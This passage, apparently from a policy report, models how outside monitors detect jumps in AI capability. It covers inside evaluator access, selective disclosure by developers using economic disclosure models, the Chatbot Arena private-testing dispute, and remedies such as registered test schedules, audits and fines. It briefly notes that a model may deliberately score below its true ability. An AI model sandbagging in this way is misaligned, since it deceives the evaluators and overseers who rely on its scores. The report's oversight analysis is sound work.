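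The next table varies the assumptions for a doubling of growth, with all delays in months.

| Assumption | Public results | Monthly inside readings | Weekly inside readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Equally rare false alarms per year | 6.0 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Half of the error variance shared by all tests of a model | 6.2 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Disclosure delay of seven months | 11.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
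| Two weeks to process each result | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Shared errors and two weeks of processing | 6.7 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

Weekly readings lose most of their advantage over monthly ones when successive tests share errors. The third row assumes that a new internal model arrives every seven weeks, so weekly tests mostly repeat the previous test's error, and the advantage falls from 1.4 months to 0.4. The advantage of inside readings over public ones hardly changes, so a monitor with limited bargaining power should ask for current monthly results before more frequent ones.

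Inside access is much more valuable when companies take longer to disclose their models, so it serves partly as insurance against greater secrecy. If companies went back to keeping models secret for seven months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, monthly inside readings would save 7.6 months in detecting a jump. With Mythos Preview's 42-day delay, they would save 2.0 months.

The table treats processing time as a constant two weeks, but a small team can fall behind. If one team needs ten days to evaluate each reading and a new one arrives every week, it will be 39 days behind after three months. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs predicts that a team of six METR researchers will "spend most of its capacity just keeping up" with Anthropic's internal documents. Weekly readings would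 so have to come from automated tests, with people investigating only when the running total approached the threshold.

Real delays will probably be longer than those in the table. Anthropic had every internal score, yet its first published hint of faster progress came about six months after the change. Part of that delay reflects the difference between having data and checking them against a fixed rule for raising an alarm. The size of the change and the earlier trend were also uncertain, whereas the formula assumes the monitor knows both.

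Inside access helps only at the companies that grant it. If a 5-point jump is equally likely at any of four companies and a monitor has monthly inside readings at one of them, the average delay until the first reading is 1.6 months by our own arithmetic, compared with two months for public data alone. According to Reuters, one measure discussed in the October negotiations would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but no single team could see the readings from all the frontier companies, so some other body would have to combine them.

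An evaluator's warning is also of limited use if it stays inside the company. Agreements could let evaluators announce immediately that a trend has broken, give the date and approximate size of the change, and explain it in a later report. Such a notice would reveal little about how a company trains its models, and outsiders would not have to wait the weeks it can take to write and redact a full report.

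## Selective disclosure and its effect on detection

Only a few evaluators work inside AI developers, so most monitors depend on the results that developers choose to publish. If developers base that choice on the results themselves, the unpublished scores differ systematically from the published ones, and a monitor that ignores this will misjudge the trend.

### Reasons to look stronger or weaker

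Firms usually publish strong results to attract customers, investors and staff. Publishing can also bring regulation, attract thieves and show rivals what is possible. In the Stanford lecture notes *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith explains that the effect of publishing good news depends largely on what the news means for the firm's competitors. Announcing a private invention that cuts the firm's costs is bad news for competitors, so it discourages them as well as impressing investors. But announcing strong demand for a product they all sell invites competition, because the news is good for them too.

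A benchmark record may discourage a smaller rival if it took an enormous computing cluster, but a record that came from a new training method shows every rival that the method is worth copying. Shlegeris writes that OpenAI was at first secretive about using reinforcement learning to train models that reason step by step. He has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew.

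A developer often cannot tell which audience will matter most. In *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Philip Bond and Yao Zeng study a risk-averse firm that doesn't know whether its audience wants a high or a low value. An extreme result would greatly please one audience and alarm the other, so the firm publishes only middling results. They cite some supporting evidence from other fields, such as the finding that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools are the most likely.

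A developer that faces both investors and regulators might behave the same way. It would then stay silent about its unusually strong and unusually disappointing models, which are the ones a monitor most needs to see.

### How selection changes a trend line

Selective disclosure does little harm to a trend if the selection stays the same. If a developer's published scores are always 2 points too high, the trend line is 2 points too high but has the right slope. But a change in how the developer selects results looks like a change in capability.

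In the following invented example, the frontier grows by a steady 15 ECI points a year. After month 4, the leading developer publishes only weaker models, which improve at half that rate. In month 12, it releases its best model.

| Month | Best model in existence | Best published model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160.0 | 160.0 |
| 2 | 162.5 | 162.5 |
| 4 | 165.0 | 165.0 |
| 6 | 167.5 | 166.25 |
| 8 | 170.0 | 167.5 |
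| 10 | 172.5 | 168.75 |
| 12 | 175.0 | 175.0 |

Outsiders see growth fall to 7.5 points a year and then a sudden rise. A monitor that fitted a new trend to the slow months would expect 170 points in month 12. The new model would score 5 points above that, a gap as large as the level jump in the earlier worked example, yet it would fall exactly on the old trend (own arithmetic). Comparing each release with both trends therefore helps, as does asking developers when they first had the model. Competition limits this distortion, since a developer can hold back the public frontier only if no rival publishes an equally strong model.

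Hiding weak results makes progress look too fast. Suppose a developer starts by publishing every score but gradually becomes more selective, until after a year it publishes only the best of every ten. With the usual error of 2 points, the best of ten equally capable models scores 3.1 points too high on average, so measured growth over that year would be about 18 points instead of 15 (own arithmetic). Hiding weak results can also conceal a slowdown. If a disappointing model never appears on the chart, the line connecting the releases before and after it keeps rising.

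If developers withhold both unusually high and unusually low scores, the published scores look more precise than they are. For example, if scores have a standard deviation of 2 points around the trend, but developers publish only those within 2 points of it, the published scores have a standard deviation of 1.1. A monitor that used this figure in the cumulative-sum rule would give each score about 3.4 times its proper weight (own arithmetic), and could mistake the first published outlier for a jump in capability.

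A developer can also hide capability even if it publishes every score. Shlegeris expects companies to sell more finished applications, such as research assistants and coding tools, because the profit margins are higher. Customers would then learn less about the underlying model.

### Why silence should give a firm away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that withholding results should not work. The argument assumes that a firm can publish a result for free, that it cannot lie about the result, and that everyone knows it has one.

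Suppose firms want to look strong, and each has a score that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. If no firm published, the audience would assume an average score of 0.5, so every firm above 0.5 would do better by publishing. Once those firms publish, the silent firms are those below 0.5, and the audience assumes they average 0.25. Every firm above 0.25 now prefers to publish, which lowers the assumed score to 0.125. This process, called unravelling, continues until only the worst firm has nothing to gain from publishing.

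The proof is short. Let *P* be the score that the audience assumes for a silent firm. Firms below *P* stay silent, so a correct audience would have to assume their average:

P = average of all scores below P

But the average of the scores below *P* is less than *P*, unless *P* is the lowest possible score. So *P* cannot stay above that minimum.

The argument reverses for firms that want to look weak. The weakest firms publish first to prove their weakness, the audience then takes silence as a sign of strength, and eventually all but the strongest have published. If the assumptions held for AI, a monitor could learn about hidden jumps by treating every silent developer as extremely capable.

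### Where the argument breaks down

The first weak assumption is that publishing costs nothing. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that even a fixed cost stops the unravelling. The cost may come from verifying the result or from helping competitors. Smith gives the condition for a firm that wants to look strong: it publishes only if its score is above a threshold *T*, where

T − c = average of all scores below T

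and *c* is the cost. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average below *T* is *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*. A cost of 0.1 is enough to keep the bottom 20% of results secret. For a firm that wants to look weak, the same cost hides the top 20% (own arithmetic).

*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that there can also be an equilibrium in which firms disclose more than this threshold implies because the audience interprets silence as pessimistically as possible. An AI monitor could do the same, but it would then have to treat every late report as a possible jump. This would also harm firms with nothing to report, and the monitor's warnings would soon lose credibility.

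The other weak assumption is that the audience knows a result exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not harm the business. One answer, which later work built on, is that outsiders cannot tell a manager who is hiding something from one who knows nothing, and an uninformed manager cannot prove that he is uninformed. This seems the more serious problem for AI monitors, who often don't know whether a developer has finished a model, run a particular test or looked at the outcome.

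A developer can also hide how many results it has. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a hedge fund with a private trial period whose length outsiders don't know. The fund can leave out its bad early returns and claim a shorter record. Similarly, a developer that ran 40 benchmarks can publish 15 and let outsiders assume it ran no others.

The age of a result can also affect whether it is disclosed. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models firms whose observations are accurate when made, but the quantity being observed keeps changing. If certifying an observation costs anything, firms certify the fresh ones and withhold those that are too old. The model assumes that the quantity tends to return to its average, which AI capability does not, so its thresholds do not carry over. But it does suggest that a developer may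 be silent for an innocent reason, because it has not tested anything recently.

### Dye's model for a firm that hides its strength (own application)

How much a firm can hide depends on how sure the monitor is that a result exists. Smith derives Dye's threshold for a firm that wants to look strong. In the version here, the firm instead wants to seem as weak as possible, results are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and publishing is free. The monitor believes a result exists with probability *q*.

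The firm publishes a result below some threshold *T* and hides anything above it. A silent firm is therefore in one of two situations. With probability 1 − *q* it has no result, and the monitor's best guess of its capability is ½. With probability *q*(1 − *T*) it is hiding a result, which averages (1 + *T*)/2. The monitor's estimate *S* for a silent firm is the weighted average of the two:

S = [(1 − q) × ½ + q(1 − T) × (1 + T)/2] / [(1 − q) + q(1 − T)]

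A firm with a result exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between publishing it and staying silent, so *S* = *T*. Substituting *T* for *S* and simplifying gives

qT² − 2T + 1 = 0

and the solution between 0 and 1 is

T = (1 − √(1 − q)) / q

| Chance that a result exists | Threshold for hiding | Share of results hidden | Chance that a silent firm is hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.59 | 41% | 29% |
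| 90% | 0.76 | 24% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.91 | 9% | 90% |
| 100% | 1.00 | none | – |

If each firm has a 50% chance of having a result to report, the monitor assumes a capability of 0.59 for a silent firm, while the hidden results average 0.79. The monitor knows the firms' motive for hiding results and draws the best possible conclusion, but it cannot tell the few firms that are hiding results from the many that have none.

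The last few percentage points of certainty that a developer has a result matter a great deal. Raising the probability from 90% to 99% reduces the hidden share from 24% to 9%, and getting that share below 5% takes a probability of more than 99.7%. A fixed testing schedule can provide this certainty. If everyone knows that a developer runs a given set of tests on the first of each month, it can't pretend to have no result, so the schedule helps even if publication remains voluntary.

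The model is limited to a single decision by a firm with a single motive, and it assumes that publication is free. Smith notes that real managers publish bad news more often than such models predict, possibly to build a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits. AI developers may do the same, as Anthropic did when it published unflattering details of its models' behaviour.

### What a run of silences tells a monitor

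This calculation combines Dye's model with the cumulative-sum rule from the earlier worked example and keeps that example's error of 2 ECI points (own arithmetic). Suppose the developer wants to seem weak, so it hides any score above the threshold where publishing would make it look more capable than silence does. After an unannounced jump of 5 points, the monitor still interprets silence using the old trend, so nearly all of the new scores are above the threshold and the developer hides them.

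Silence thus becomes more common after a jump, and the monitor can add the logarithm of that ratio to its running total as if silence were a reading:

log [ P(silence after a jump) / P(silence before a jump) ]

| Chance that a result exists at each test date | Hidden before the jump | Hidden after the jump | Log units per silence | Silences in a row needed to reach 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 39% | 99% | 0.36 | 9 |
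| 90% | 18% | 95% | 1.28 | 3 |
| 99% | 4% | 78% | 2.71 | 2 |

With monthly tests, a reliable schedule would cut the time to an alarm from nine months to two or three, even if no scores were published. If every monthly result were published, detection would take 1.7 readings on average, so a reliable schedule recovers much of the speed lost when results are withheld.

However, the monitor has to be right about the developer's motive. A run of silences that suggests a 5-point jump at a developer that wants to look weak is equally strong evidence of a 5-point fall at one that wants to look strong. If the monitor doesn't know the motive, it can tell that something has probably changed but not in which direction. The calculation also treats each missing result as independent of the last, so a developer that stops testing for three months because of a security problem would set off a false alarm.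 A developer could also avoid an alarm by publishing a mediocre score from an older model. A run of silences therefore gives the monitor good reason to ask questions, but not enough evidence to announce a jump.

### Sensors that stay silent on purpose

Engineers use missing readings far more successfully, because their sensors follow a rule that the monitor has chosen. *Quickest Change Detection in Adaptive Censoring Sensor Networks* (Ren, Johansson and colleagues, 2015) studies battery-powered sensors that can measure constantly but send only some of their readings. Each sensor withholds readings in a middle range, which give little evidence either way, and sends the rest. The central computer has the range, so it can add the correct amount to its running total for every missing reading. When the total rises above a set level, the computer switches the sensors to sending every reading.

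In a simulation with three sensors and a shift of half a standard deviation, sending 10% of readings before the change delayed the alarm by only 7 time steps, on top of the roughly 20 that full reporting would take (own arithmetic for the 20). In another simulation, sending 40% delayed it by about 1.2 steps. Sending randomly chosen readings performed much worse, especially when the sensors could send few.

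A strategic developer withholds extreme readings and publishes uninformative ones, using a rule that it does not reveal and can change at any time. How the results are selected matters more than how many are published, so a monitor could learn more from a tenth of a cooperative developer's results than from most of a strategic developer's.

The sensors' rule could be a model for a reporting agreement. A developer would run agreed tests every month, report immediately if a score was more than 3 points from the expected trend, and otherwise confirm only that it had run them. This would keep most of its results from competitors. But somebody would still have to check that the developer followed the rule, because a company, unlike a sensor, has a stake in the outcome.

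### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI involves withholding weak results. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some developers privately tested many versions there before a release, and that only the released version's score became public.

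The researchers collected data from the site between January and March 2025. They found 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Including the site's separate leaderboard for images raised Meta's count to 43. They found none from academic labs.

They then tried the practice themselves by submitting two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

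LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that its rules on testing before release have been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many versions as the site has capacity for. It also points out that the error margins of the two identical copies overlap. Its strongest objection is to a simulated gain of about 100 points, which came from a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. An early version of the paper was inconsistent on this, giving about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. By LMArena's analysis, choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds around 11 points, and this advantage disappears as new votes come in.

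LMArena is right that a 17-point difference between identical copies is ordinary noise, but picking the higher of two noisy scores still inflates the result. Given the error margins of those copies, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average, or about 10 with the smaller errors implied by LMArena's estimate (own arithmetic). An error of this size is far less than 100 points but can still move a model past several competitors.

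Software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's reply did not address the unpublished scores, which would have helped outsiders judge how well each company was doing. A company that needs 27 attempts to produce one good model is in a different position from one that needs two. LMArena did promise that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at the same time, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes after its release. Those votes would eventually correct the published score, but the scores of the other versions would remain unpublished.

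The same practice could cause a false alarm on a trend chart. If developers in the earlier ECI example started publishing only the best of six equally good versions, whose scores had independent errors, the running total would rise on average even though capability had not changed. With the best of ten, the monitor would raise a false alarm after about four models (own arithmetic). An index that combines many benchmarks is harder to inflate this way, because a version that is lucky on one test is usually not lucky on all of them.

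### Withholding or ordinary delay?

One can rarely prove that a developer withheld a result, because this requires showing that the result existed, that the developer knew about it, and that the developer could have published it but decided not to.

The private Arena scores existed, but the site kept them off the leaderboard because it lists only released models. The redactions in METR's report on Anthropic definitely withhold information, but they do so openly, since readers know that something is missing and METR can object. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, which bars publication of results on internal models, is similar. The months before GPT-4 was released and the weeks before the Mythos Preview results were published are harder to classify, because both companies had testing to do and outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay was necessary.

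None of these cases proves that a leading developer hid a jump to seem weaker. This is only mildly reassuring, because successful concealment would leave no public record. A model may also deliberately score below its true ability, and even a developer that publishes everything would then report scores that are too low.

Ordinary delays and deliberate withholding need different remedies. A deadline or a larger testing team can shorten an ordinary delay, but addressing deliberate withholding requires something that makes hiding results harder or less beneficial.

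### Remedies and what they change

| Remedy | What it changes | How a developer could still hide a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Test schedule registered in advance | Outsiders know which results exist | Test a weak version, or keep the results secret at a cost |
| Random audits | The chance that someone finds a hidden result | Leave no written record |
| Fines | The profit from hiding | Pay the fine if secrecy is worth more |
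| Protection for whistleblowers | The number of people who might speak up | Tell fewer people |
| Comparison with computing power or revenue | Outsiders' estimate of whether a strong model exists | Disguise the purpose of the computing |

Registered schedules look like the best place to start, because they address several of the failures. A developer would announce in advance which tests it will run, when, with which software, and how it will choose the version to test. It then couldn't claim to have no result, quietly drop the bad ones, or pick the luckiest of ten versions. Kwon and Casper point out that drug companies already have to submit detailed trial protocols to the US regulator before they begin testing. To protect its secrets, a developer could publish only a digital fingerprint of each result on the day of the test, which would let outsiders check later that it had not altered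 the figures.

A schedule does not remove the disadvantages of publishing, so companies would still hide some strong results even if everyone knew those results existed. Confidential filing would reduce these disadvantages. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could also offer companies access to energy and better security in exchange for transparency about their internal systems.

Random audits suit a regulator with a small budget. If an auditor has a 20% chance of visiting in any month and always finds hidden results, a developer that hides a result for six months has a 74% chance of being caught (own arithmetic). A yearly audit on a known date gives a developer more time to prepare. Both kinds of audit require access to the raw test records, since a summary written by the company would not reveal a missing result.

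Fines have to be large to stop all hiding. In the version of Dye's model above, with a 90% chance that a result exists, an expected fine worth 0.1 on the capability scale reduces the share of results that are hidden from 24% to 15%, and an expected fine of 0.25 reduces it to 7%. To stop all hiding, the expected fine must reach 0.5, the difference between seeming average and being known as the best. If the chance of detection is only 20%, the actual fine has to be five times the expected fine (own arithmetic).

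The effect of a penalty for hiding bad news also depends on who receives the money. In *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, Dye (2017) studies a seller who must pay damages to the buyer if caught hiding bad news, and finds that raising the damages makes the seller disclose less. Dye explains in a 2015 draft that buyers will pay a silent seller more if they expect compensation later, which makes silence more attractive. The result holds as long as the expected damages are smaller than the amount the buyer overpaid. It applies to investors who sue a company for hiding weak results, but not to fines paid to the state, because those don't raise the price buyers will pay.

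Whistleblowers can reveal results that never reached an official record. If 20 people know about a hidden model, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given month, there is an 18% chance each month that at least one will (own arithmetic, with invented numbers). Dismissals like the three at OpenAI could lower that chance. According to Kwon and Casper, California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report risks, while New York's RAISE Act has no such protection. Legal protection also helps less when a company restricts a project to five trusted people, because there are fewer potential witnesses than on a large team.

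Comparisons with other data can show that a missing score probably exists, though not what it is. If a company has spent several months running a cluster large enough for a new frontier model, it very likely has test results by the end. The EU's notification rule is useful for the same reason. In the calculation above, when the monitor's confidence that a result exists rose from 50% to 90%, the number of silences needed for an alarm fell from nine to three.

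Revenue is a weaker signal than computing power. Sales that grow much faster than published scores may mean that a model is better than its benchmarks suggest, but they may also reflect lower prices or better marketing. A model used only inside the company earns nothing directly, so a monitor looking for hidden models should give more weight to computing power.
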